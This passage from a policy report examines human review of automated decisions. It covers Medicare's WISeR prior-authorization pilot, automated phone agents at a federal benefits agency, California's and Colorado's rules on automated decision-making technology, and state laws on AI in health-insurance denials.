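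The agency also introduced automated agents on its national phone line while it was cutting its workforce from about 57,000 to 50,000. Automated systems handled 40 per cent of calls in fiscal year 2026, and the average wait fell to 5.6 minutes.

Neither number shows whether callers who needed a person reached one. A caller might hang up because the software answered her question or because it kept misunderstanding her. The agency's 2025 average covered time on hold but not the hours a caller might wait for a promised callback. More useful figures would be the share of callers who asked for a person and got one, and the share who had to call again about the same problem, but the agency's headline statistics include neither.

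OMB's appeals clause probably does not help these callers. An automated agent that only answers questions makes no decision about benefits, so callers have nothing to appeal. If it wrongly tells a widow that she cannot claim benefits, she may never apply, and the agency will have no refusal on record.

### An individual's circumstances in Medicare

Medicare has some of the most specific federal rules on how software may affect a person's case. Since 2024, private Medicare Advantage plans have had to decide whether care is medically necessary based on the individual patient's circumstances. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explained that a plan may use an algorithm to help it decide, but may not rely on data about other patients in place of the patient's own history, her doctor's recommendations and her clinical notes. A physician or another suitable health professional must review any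 decision that care is not medically necessary before the plan issues the denial.

Under these rules, a plan could use a forecast such as nH Predict's to help decide how long a patient stays in rehabilitation, but could not end her stay on the predicted day based on the forecast alone. Public figures on Medicare Advantage denials do not separate out decisions that involved software, so they cannot show how well plans follow the rules.

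In January 2026 CMS brought AI-assisted review to traditional Medicare, where doctors had rarely needed approval before treating a patient. The program, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), is a six-year pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators. A different technology company reviews doctors' requests in each state. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, KFF expected a modest effect in the first year, partly because relatively few patients use these treatments.

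CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the process:

1. The doctor sends the patient's records to the company, directly or through the contractor that normally handles Medicare claims. The company must be able to accept requests by phone, fax and post as well as online.
2. The company may approve the request automatically, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review it before the company refuses it.
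3. The company should normally reply within three days, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient.
4. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as many times as necessary and ask to discuss it with another clinician.
5. If the patient wants the treatment anyway, the doctor must first warn her in writing that Medicare may not pay.

According to the Senate record reproduced by Congress.wiki (2026), Medicare denies the claim that follows a refused request, and that denial can then be appealed through the ordinary process. A patient therefore has to receive the treatment, and risk the bill, before she can appeal. If she cannot afford that risk, she depends on her doctor to resubmit the request.

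A doctor can also treat the patient without asking first, but the same company will then review the claim before Medicare pays it. The doctor can choose when the review happens, but neither the doctor nor the patient can opt out of the company's software.

### Do WISeR's clinicians correct its software?

CMS pays the companies a share of the money their reviews save. It tries to discourage wrongful refusals by auditing decisions, reducing payments to companies with poor quality scores and paying nothing for a refusal that a patient or doctor successfully appeals. It can also remove a company from the pilot. But records that EFF obtained through a lawsuit show that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent.

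A company could profit from wrongful refusals even after deductions. Suppose each refused treatment saves Medicare $2,000 and the company receives a tenth of that. A hundred wrongful refusals would earn it $20,000. If patients overturn 12 of them on appeal and the company also loses 10 per cent of its remaining fee, it still keeps $15,840. The threat of removal may restrain a company more than these deductions do, but only if CMS's audits find the errors that nobody appeals.

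Texas provides the clearest figures on what the reviewers do. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that about 62 per cent of requests in Texas were approved initially, and that the rate rose to 84 per cent after a physician reviewed the rest. If both percentages refer to all requests, physicians approved about 58 per cent of those they reviewed (22 of every 38).

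Whether this is good or bad news depends on when the review took place. If it was the review required before a refusal, the physicians disagreed with the first result more often than they accepted it, so they were not rubber-stamping it. If doctors had to contest a refusal to get this review, the required clinician had already approved many refusals that were later overturned. The two percentages don't show which kind of review this was, and they cover a short period in one state.

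EFF's records show that two WISeR companies together refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, the company for Washington, had a refusal rate above 50 per cent. By comparison, private Medicare plans denied 12 per cent of standard requests, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*. Some difference is expected because CMS chose the treatments under review on suspicion of overuse. But Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that CMS itself told Virtix in March of "denial patterns that raise questions" and of decision letters that were incomplete or blank; a doctor cannot tell from a blank letter what evidence to add.

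### Waiting for a decision

Delay is the best-documented problem in WISeR. Hanson describes how CMS sent warnings to four of the six companies in the first three months. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. In Arizona, CMS learned that the company had sent no decision letters. One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to a status report that EFF published. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) reported in September that CMS had required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing its 72-hour deadline.

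The New Jersey company took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. The Arizona company blamed a rushed start and said its technical problems had not affected the clinical reviews. That may be true, but a careful review does not help a patient whose doctor never receives the decision.

Ohio's fallback covered only part of the process. About a month before the launch, the state's contractor, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. This was a sensible fallback for patients, because Medicare would bear the cost of the delay by paying for some unnecessary treatment. Yet in March doctors in Ohio were still complaining of long waits, and one reported waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number that accompanies a decision. Innovaccer's online portal had also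 missed its extended February deadline.

Washington hospitals reported similar waits. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from the office of Sen. Maria Cantwell, draws on a survey of 16 hospitals by their state association. Procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval, according to Hanson's account. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape. The hospitals and doctors have an interest in avoiding advance approval, but CMS's own letters support their complaints about delay. The letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed.

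Some patients may never have reached the review. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) summarizes a study that used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In WISeR's first six months, patients there had 15 per cent fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected, and nearly 20 per cent fewer of the other treatments studied. The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed.

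The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of the fall in care came from refusals and delays, but some doctors may have stopped suggesting a treatment to avoid the paperwork. If a patient needed that treatment, even perfect reviewers could not correct the mistake, because there would be no refusal for a clinician to check or the patient to appeal.

CMS has evidently not published enough figures to show how appeals are working. In a June 2026 letter, members of Congress asked it for each state's approval and denial numbers, waiting times and appeal rate (Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene, 2026).

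Attempts to end WISeR have so far failed. In May 2026 GAO found that the pilot was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect, and that it "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. The finding allowed senators to seek a fast-track repeal, but in July they voted 50 to 46 against considering it. A House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but Congress left the ban out of the stopgap spending law that runs until 11 December 2026. CMS may still add treatments to the pilot. According to EFF, a 2025 planning document listed cancer treatment and air ambulances among the possibilities. A wait of several weeks for either could do far more harm than it does for most back injections.

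### Missing totals

These four programmes cannot show how the rest of the government performs. For its 2024 inventory, OMB asked agencies whether people affected by each rights-impacting use of AI could contest the result or opt out in favour of a human. Neither OMB nor GAO appears to have published a government-wide total of the answers. There also appears to be no public count of the high-impact uses that missed the April 2026 deadline for adopting the minimum practices.

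A count of missed deadlines would leave out some unprotected people, because an agency that waives a safeguard or decides that a system is not high-impact has no deadline to meet for that safeguard. Published waiver summaries can reveal individual decisions of this kind, but they do not record how many people lost a review as a result.

The inventories also depend on agencies listing their systems. ID.me told GAO that it used AI to check taxpayers' identities, but the IRS had not listed this use in its inventory or applied its AI oversight policies to it. An agency can easily overlook software that a contractor runs, even when millions of people have to use it.

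Even when an agency lists a system, a "yes" to the question about appeals may leave out important limits on those appeals. CMS could truthfully answer "yes" for WISeR, although a patient can appeal only after receiving the treatment.

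## What do California and Colorado require of businesses?

OMB's memoranda do not apply to private companies. From 1 January 2027, California and Colorado will require many companies to offer a human alternative or a human review when software decides who gets a job, a home or a loan. Both states call the software automated decision-making technology (ADMT), but they define it differently. If an employee reads the software's score before deciding, the company can fall outside California's rules but still be subject to Colorado's.

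### Which decisions count in California?

California's rules implement the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law, and apply only to businesses that the Act covers. A business is covered if its annual revenue exceeds about $28 million, it handles the personal information of at least 100,000 people or households a year, or it earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A landlord with forty flats probably meets none of these thresholds.

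The rules apply when a covered business uses ADMT to make a "significant decision", which means providing or denying someone financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or contract work, or health care. The final definition of ADMT, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, is technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. The definition does not require machine learning, so a company's fixed scoring formula can qualify, whereas OMB's memoranda exclude such formulas.

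A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the software's output to make the decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, examine it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to decide differently based on what they find.

Suppose a property company's software scores rental applications and automatically refuses everyone below 50. The company is using ADMT. If an employee instead reads each applicant's score and references and is free to accept someone with a 45, the company is not using ADMT and owes applicants no notice, opt-out or appeal under these rules. Having an employee click "confirm" on a list of names would not be enough, because she would not have analysed the applications.

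The three conditions cover what the employee knows, does and may do, but not how often she disagrees with the software, so a company whose staff follow the score in 99 cases out of 100 could still meet them. Michigan's unemployment agency later reversed 44 per cent of the fraud findings that had gone to an investigator. A private company with a similar process could still argue that California's rules don't cover such decisions because an investigator was involved in each one.

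### An opt-out or an appeal, at the business's choice

A business that uses ADMT must give people a notice no later than when it collects the information it plans to process. In the notice, the business must explain what kind of output the software produces, which categories of information affect that output, how the business uses the output and what part any human plays. It must also explain how to opt out, what process it will use for people who do, and that it may not retaliate against them.

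This is close to the opt-out in the Blueprint and is easy to use. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* notes that a business may not demand extra identifying information before honouring the request.

However, a business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. The person affected has no say in which one the business offers. Appeals usually take less staff time than an opt-out, so many businesses will probably choose the appeal. Someone who thinks the software misread her record may lose little, since she can point out the mistake on appeal, but only the opt-out would help a person who objects to being judged by software at all.

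Two more exceptions let a business deny the opt-out without offering an appeal instead. The first covers decisions to admit a student or hire a worker, if the business uses the software solely to assess the person's ability to perform in the course or job. The second covers software used solely to allocate work or set pay. In both cases the software must work for the business's purpose and not unlawfully discriminate, but the rules set no minimum accuracy.

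For example, an employer could score applicants on a programming test and reject the lowest half without offering them an opt-out or an appeal. If its software instead predicted how soon each applicant would resign, the exception would probably not apply, because the prediction does not measure ability to do the job. In both cases, applicants would still be entitled to the notice and could ask how the software had used their information.

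Neither exception covers dismissal, so a delivery company in California that lets software dismiss drivers will have to offer them an opt-out or an appeal, even if they are independent contractors. Colorado's law covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so it would not protect contract drivers like those in the Bloomberg article that the Blueprint cited.

The agency dropped the exception for security, fraud prevention and safety that was in its first draft, but some summaries of the rules, including one in National Law Review, still list it.

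### How California's drafts became narrower

The California Privacy Protection Agency first invited comments on its automated decisionmaking rules in February 2023 and published a formal proposal in November 2024. According to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, it issued a revised text on 9 May 2025, its board adopted the rules on 24 July, and the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them on 22 September.

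The definition of ADMT changed most. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology that would "substantially facilitate" human decision-making, meaning its output was a key factor in a person's decision. Under that wording, the employee who reads each applicant's score alongside the references would probably have been using ADMT. The company would have had to tell applicants about the software and offer them an opt-out or an appeal.

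Businesses objected that the agency was exceeding its powers. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued in February 2025 that the draft created opt-out rights absent from the privacy statute, and that any opt-out had to be limited to significant decisions made without human involvement. The agency largely adopted this limit in its final definition.

The narrower version is easier to apply because a business does not have to work out how heavily each manager relied on a score. But it leaves out what may be the most common arrangement, in which software recommends and a person approves. People worked this way in most of the experiments described earlier, and they often followed bad advice.

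The agency made smaller cuts that also affect human review. It deleted a proposed instruction that businesses evaluate the need for human involvement when they assess a system's risks (California Privacy Protection Agency). People can still complain to the agency and the state's attorney general if a business refuses to correct their data, but the agency dropped a requirement that the business tell them so.

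### Colorado's first law

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, Senate Bill 24-205, to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems. It required businesses to offer an appeal to anyone who received an adverse decision. The appeal had to include human review if technically feasible, unless an appeal would be against the person's interests, for instance because delay could endanger her life.

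A business would have found it hard to refuse a human review as technically infeasible. A lender, for example, can nearly always have someone read a loan file, however expensive the review.

Colorado's legislature postponed the law to 30 June 2026 and then replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), senators introduced the bill on 1 May, it passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

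The new law does not repeal the 2024 law until 1 January 2027, which left the 2024 law's status unclear for six months. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) reported in June that readers were about to gain a right of appeal. They may have gained it formally, but the state had suspended enforcement after a lawsuit, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026), and Zweifel-Keegan calls the 2024 law "never implemented".

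### Who counts as a meaningful reviewer?

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when automated decision-making technology (ADMT) "materially influences" a consequential decision. Its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. Consequential decisions are those about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. They include some pricing decisions, such as setting a deposit so high that it effectively denies someone a flat.

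The law gives people no opt-out, though Colorado's separate privacy statute lets them opt out of some profiling. If the decision goes against them, they can ask for instructions on correcting the data and for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration. The business designates the reviewer, who must have the authority to approve, change or override the decision, and who:

- considers relevant primary evidence that is available;
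- has training in how to conduct the review;
- does not default to the software's output;
- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

This definition reflects much of the research on human reviewers. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught faulty scores because they could compare them with their own records, and Colorado's reviewer must also look at such evidence. The ban on defaulting to the output is harder to check. A reviewer who upholds a refusal may have found the evidence convincing or may simply have trusted the output, and the letter to the applicant could look the same either way. A very low reversal rate across thousands of reviews might raise suspicion, but the law does not require businesses to publish their reversal rates.

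The state's attorney general had to write detailed rules. Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft of 11 August, would have required, where feasible, a reviewer who had not made the original decision and did not report to the person who had. It would also have barred senior managers from steering the reviewer or retaliating, which would address the kind of pressure that naviHealth's staff reportedly faced to keep to an algorithm's prediction. Businesses would also have had to record the times of each review, which would expose denials approved at a rate of one a second.

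The draft also said that ADMT "may not assist" in the review. That would rule out a second AI system that recommends whether to uphold the refusal. It would probably still allow a program that finds the relevant page of a file, because the statute excludes tools used solely to organise or summarise information for human review.

### What is commercially reasonable?

A business must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the statute does not define. A company that counted only its own gains and losses could refuse a review that costs $30 if it expected to earn $20 from the customer.

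The August draft rejected this reading. It listed seven factors for a business to weigh together:

1. the type of review required;
2. the size of the harm to the person;
3. whether the harm is reversible;
4. the value of looking at the available evidence;
5. the business's size and capacity;
6. the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review;
7. the availability of qualified reviewers.

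The business would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, such as housing, the department would presume that a review was reasonable unless it was technically or financially impossible or could not change the result. The factors resemble the calculation in the costing section because they include the applicant's loss as well as the company's. But they are not weighted, so a medium-sized lender could not tell whether it must review its refusal of a $500 credit limit.

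### Who is left out in Colorado?

Colorado's law sets no minimum business size and also covers non-profit organisations, so it covers many landlords and employers that California's rules do not. Its exemptions mostly depend on the kind of organisation or decision.

Most of Colorado's law does not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy statute, such as hospitals, health insurers and state Medicaid programmes, except when they act as employers. The stroke patient in the home-care example would therefore get no review under the law, even though health care and public benefits are on its list. California's rules would not help her either, because they apply to businesses, not state agencies. In either state she would have to rely on her existing right to a Medicaid hearing.

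Insurers that comply with Colorado's separate law on algorithms in insurance count as complying with this one. Schools and universities can use their existing procedures for challenging student records. The law also excludes low-stakes decisions, such as routine scheduling, and fraud-prevention technology, including identity checks. A face scan like the one that kept applicants from Colorado's unemployment benefits would probably be exempt, even if a private company ran it for its own customers.

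A separate provision of the statute lets businesses withhold information that would compromise a fraud check, which is reasonable because a criminal could use the details to evade it. With that protection in place, the statute could still have let an honest person ask an employee to look at her passport.

### One rejected tenant in two states

Suppose a woman applies to rent a flat from a company that manages 12,000 homes across California and Colorado. She has rented from it before, and its records list three breaches of her old lease but omit that the company investigated two of them and cleared her. Its software scores her 41 out of 100, and the company automatically refuses anyone below 50.

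| Stage | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Before the company scores her | A notice explains the software, her rights and the alternative process | A prominent public notice that the company uses the software is enough |
| Choosing a human instead | She can opt out, unless the company offers an appeal | No opt-out under this law |
| After the refusal | She can ask what score she received and how the software produced it | Within 30 days the company must describe the decision and the software's part in it |
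| Correcting the record | She can use the general right to correct data in the state's privacy law | She can have the lease record corrected, but not the score itself |
| Human review | A reviewer who can overturn the refusal, if the company chose to offer appeals | A meaningful review, to the extent commercially reasonable |

If the California company offers the opt-out, she has to decide whether to take it before she has any reason to think her record is wrong. If she opts out, an employee would assess her without the software but might consult the same incomplete list of breaches. If the company offers an appeal, she can first ask for her data, notice the omission and send the letters that cleared her. In her case the appeal works better, as long as the reviewer reads the letters.

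Colorado's August draft discusses an almost identical case, in which a company refuses to renew a lease. According to the draft, checking whether the software worked properly would be pointless, because it would still not have the missing fact. The reviewer would have to consider the tenant's evidence directly. If her record had been complete and spotless, the reviewer would instead have to find out whether the software had malfunctioned. The company could then repair it and run her application again, or have a person make a new decision.

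Winning the review may not get her the flat. The draft would have required the company to suspend the adverse outcome "where possible" until the review was finished. This is simple when a tenant is renewing her lease. For a new applicant, the company would have to keep the flat empty for up to 45 days, the draft's deadline for a review, and would probably argue that this was impossible.

The result can differ if a letting agent reads the applicant's score and file, agrees with the software and refuses her. California's rules no longer apply if the agent understands the score and has the authority to ignore it. In Colorado, she keeps her right to a review if the score influenced the agent. She might also be worse off in California because its rules would not require the company to tell her that software had scored her.

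The two states also treat loan applications differently. California lists lending as a significant decision, but its privacy law exempts personal information that banks handle under the federal financial privacy statute, so many bank customers will get neither an opt-out nor an appeal. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that Colorado's law applies to several kinds of data that California's rules exempt. A Colorado lender can add the required information about software and human review to the refusal notice it already sends under federal credit law.

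### Can a lender review thousands of refusals?

At a public hearing on 26 October 2026, banks and other businesses asked Colorado to reconsider its rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that they were concerned about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to prepare. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the department had published no estimate of what compliance would cost. The Chamber considered some duties, such as naming every original source of each applicant's data, unworkable for companies that make many decisions.

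The objection to review itself is that there are too many decisions to review. Lenders use software because they have to answer applicants within seconds, often about small loans. Suppose a lender refuses a million applications a year and 12 per cent of those applicants ask for a review. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 60,000 hours, enough work for 40 people. At $60 an hour they would cost $3.6 million, or $3.60 for each refusal. That makes review expensive but hardly impossible, though the cost may exceed the profit on very small loans.

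The August draft included a cheaper option for lenders. In its example, a shopper applies for a store's credit card at the till and software rejects her application. The reviewer confirms that the software was working and that her credit score was below the store's threshold, and does not have to look at any other evidence. If each check takes five minutes, the lender in the example needs seven reviewers and spends $600,000.

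This example is hard to reconcile with the statute, which forbids reviewers from defaulting to the software's output. A reviewer who checks only that the software applied its threshold comes close to doing that. The shopper learns that the software applied the threshold correctly, but if her credit score is wrong, the reviewer will not discover the error. She would have to correct her credit report first and then ask the store to reconsider.

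Crenshaw argued that the draft already imposed too much on reviewers because the statute requires only a trained person with the authority to override the decision. But under the statute's definition, the reviewer must also consider the evidence, understand the output and not defer to it. Crenshaw's complaint is stronger where the department added conditions that the legislature had not mentioned.

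Consumer groups wanted stricter rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay welcomed the draft as a step forward but objected that it left companies several ways to escape their duties. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility".

### Did the software influence the decision?

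The two sides also disagreed about how to tell when an employee's decision is really the software's. Under the department's revised draft of 6 October, it would presume that an output about a person had influenced the decision if the decision-maker had reviewed it and it was "consistent with the outcome". A company could rebut this presumption, for example by showing that the employee had independently reviewed substantial information.

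Crenshaw objected that this confused correlation with causation and penalised accuracy, because a careful employee will often reach the same answer as good software. If an employee and a program each decide 90 per cent of yes-or-no cases correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in 82 per cent of cases without either influencing the other.

Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports that the attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November. In the wording Staney quotes, the department still presumes that an output such as a score or recommendation influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". The employer can rebut this with evidence of what else the recruiter considered, how much time she had and whether she could disagree with the output.

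This is a better test than agreement, since seeing an answer first tends to distort people's judgement. It also gives employers a reason to change the order of work. If a recruiter records her decision before she opens the score, the employer has good evidence that the score did not determine it. California's definition doesn't give employers that reason, because an employee who reads the score first can still count as human involvement.

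The presumption will mean more work for companies whose staff already judge cases independently, because they will now have to document that independence. Without it, though, a rejected applicant would have to prove what a recruiter was thinking when she looked at a screen.

### Who enforces the rights?

Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's duties of notice, correction and review. A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, but the law creates no new right for individuals to sue. People can still sue under older laws, for instance if the decision was discriminatory.

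Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks the company can fix the violation, he must first send it a notice and give it 60 days to do so. He can skip this step if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The delay works for a missing web link, which a company can easily add for everyone, but less well for the rejected tenant. Suppose the company tells her about the refusal after 30 days, ignores her request for a review for the 45 days in the August draft, and then immediately receives a notice from the attorney general. It would have until day 135 to comply, and by then she would presumably have found somewhere else to live.

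The legislature gave the Department of Law only $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would need the equivalent of two-fifths of an extra full-time employee. The department can also use its existing consumer-protection staff, but it is unlikely to pursue many individual complaints. From January 2028, it must report each year how many cases it has brought and how many companies failed to correct a violation in time.

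The department also told businesses that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjusted to the rules. Crenshaw replied that this promise was not binding and asked for a grace period of at least twelve months. The concern is reasonable, particularly because Attorney General Phil Weiser's second term ends in January 2027 and his successor may have other priorities. Under the same promise, a company that merely neglects an applicant's request may face no consequences at first.

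Californians cannot sue over these rights either, because the privacy law allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches. The state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the rules.

### The xAI lawsuit and federal override

xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, challenged Colorado's 2024 law in court in April 2026. Mills reported on 8 October that the litigation was continuing and that enforcement remained suspended. Colorado has since decided to replace that law, so much of the suit may become irrelevant in January. To stop the new right to human review, xAI or another company would have to show what is wrong with the 2026 law, which places fewer duties on businesses.

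Federal politicians have also tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. His order singled out Colorado's 2024 law for criticism, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Tech Times reported in June 2026 that a bill to override Colorado's law was stuck in a congressional committee. On 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still expected both states' rules to start on 1 January.

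An override's effect on these rights would depend on its wording. If Congress barred states only from regulating how companies develop AI models, landlords would still have to reconsider rejected applicants. If it barred state rules on any use of AI, landlords whose software was trained on data about past tenants could stop offering reviews. Landlords who scored applicants with a fixed formula might still have to offer them, because both states' laws cover computation whether or not it involves AI.

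## What have other states required in insurance, employment and data privacy?

California and Colorado each wrote one set of rules for many kinds of automated decisions. Most other states and cities have passed laws for a single field, such as health insurance or hiring, or have added a right about automated decisions to a general privacy act. A person's protection therefore depends on both where she lives and who made the decision.

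### A clinician must make the denial

California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, requires a form of pre-decision sign-off. Software may help a health insurer decide whether to approve treatment, but it "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions, and must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

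The law covers algorithms and "other software" as well as AI, so it includes the fixed formulas that OMB's memoranda leave out. The insurer must also give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a refusal. This comes close to what Tasioulas wants from a decision-maker, because the doctor can ask that person to explain the refusal.

The law firm Reed Smith (2024) called SB 1120 "both prescriptive and vague". The law's ban on delay is an example. Suppose an insurer's software approves 900 of 1,000 requests immediately and sends the other 100 to a physician. Those 100 patients wait longer because of the software, so on a literal reading it has delayed their care, even though the law is meant to ensure that doubtful cases go to a physician.

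These laws change less than they appear to. California already barred any individual except a qualified clinician from refusing care as medically unnecessary, and SB 1120 clarified that software cannot refuse it either. Maryland's HB 820 introduced a similar ban in October 2025. Kwei explained for the state's insurance regulator, in *Use of AI for Utilization Review Denials*, that long-standing law already allowed only a physician, or a panel that includes one, to make such a denial. The physician must be certified or eligible for certification in the relevant specialty and have clinical experience of the treatment.

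Arizona's law deals more directly with physicians who sign without reading. The state already required an insurer's medical director to sign each refusal of advance approval. Since 1 July 2026, the director must also review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175* summary. Signing denials in batches, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did, would break this rule. But Arizona set no minimum time for a review, and a director who mostly follows the software could still claim to have exercised independent judgement.

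Few insurers report using AI to deny care. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) summarizes a 2025 survey by the association of state insurance regulators. Among companies selling individual major medical insurance, 68 per cent were using or exploring AI to approve requests, and 12 per cent to deny them. Approval software can still influence denials. In the example above, the physician knows that the software approved none of the 100 remaining requests, and may defer to it as the radiologists deferred to faulty suggestions. The insurer could test for this by mixing in requests that the software would have approved and checking whether the physician treats them differently.

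### How much may software contribute to a denial?

As introduced, Texas's *S.B. No. 815* would have barred insurers from using AI only as the "sole basis" of a denial. The committee version was much stricter and would have barred them from using software to suggest a denial or assist in making one. The enacted version falls between the two and prohibits an insurer's reviewers from using an automated system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination".

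The word "partly" makes this stricter than the first version, but the law leaves unclear whether software may recommend a denial to a physician. A patient could argue that a physician who relies on the recommendation has used the software to make part of the decision, especially since the law's definition of automated systems includes those that only suggest or recommend. The insurer could reply that legislators considered a ban on suggesting and assisting, then dropped it. The law applies to plans issued or renewed since January 2026 and exempts administrative support and fraud detection. The state insurance commissioner may inspect an insurer's use of the software at any time.

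Seven more states passed laws on AI in health insurance in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Some take effect later, including Georgia's in January 2027 and Illinois's in January 2028. Several use the weaker test that Texas rejected. Iowa, for example, forbids using AI as the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request, and Georgia will forbid coverage decisions based solely on software. Both also require a qualified person to make or approve a denial. If that person does the job properly, this requirement matters more than the ban on relying solely on AI or software.

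Alabama's *SB63*, in force since October, requires the clinician to be competent to evaluate the AI's recommendation in light of the patient's own case. Most of the other laws lack this requirement. A cardiologist who understands heart failure but doesn't know what data produced the recommendation might not qualify.

### Which patients do these laws reach?

State insurance laws generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage, so they would not have helped the Lokken family in its dispute with UnitedHealth. They also generally do not bind employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, which is how most Americans with employer insurance are covered. SB 1120 applies to the private plans that manage care for California's Medicaid programme only if the state obtains any federal approvals it needs. The stroke patient might get a clinician's decision if such a plan cut her home care,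 but the law would not apply if a state agency's own software cut it.

The data insurers must report may eventually show how well sign-off works. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that Washington State will require insurers to report how many requests they denied with the aid of AI. Maryland insurers must identify whether they used software in adverse decisions, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Updates to Carrier Reporting Form for Adverse Decisions and Grievances* (2025), and must report how many denials they overturned on reconsideration. If Maryland's regulator could link the two, it could compare reversal rates for denials made with and without software. As with Medicare Advantage appeals, it would also need to check a sample of denials that nobody appealed.

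Maryland legislators also considered a bill, HB 795, that would have required insurers to provide human review after an AI-assisted denial as part of their internal grievance process. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) records that its sponsor withdrew the bill in February. Similar proposals for physician oversight failed in Louisiana and New Hampshire, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

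### Refusing to be profiled

Many state privacy acts let people opt out of profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether she will pay her rent. The right normally covers only profiling that contributes to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including decisions about housing and credit.

The word "solely" can make this right easy to avoid, as in Europe's Article 22. Until July 2026, Connecticut's opt-out covered profiling only for "solely automated decisions". The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) replaced those words with "any automated decision". According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon, people can now opt out even if humans are involved in the decision. Kim (2025), in *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)*, adds that the act now also covers decisions made on a company's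 behalf, and this probably includes intermediate steps such as a contractor's score.

Colorado dealt with the same problem by dividing automated decisions into three levels. Suppose the property company from the earlier example scores a tenant at 41 when its threshold is 50:

1. In **solely automated processing**, the software refuses her and nobody looks at the case.
2. In **human reviewed automated processing**, an employee looks at the refusal but gives it too little thought to reach the third level, for instance by clicking "confirm" on a list of names.
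3. In **human involved automated processing**, the employee meaningfully considers the data or the output and has the authority to change or influence the result.

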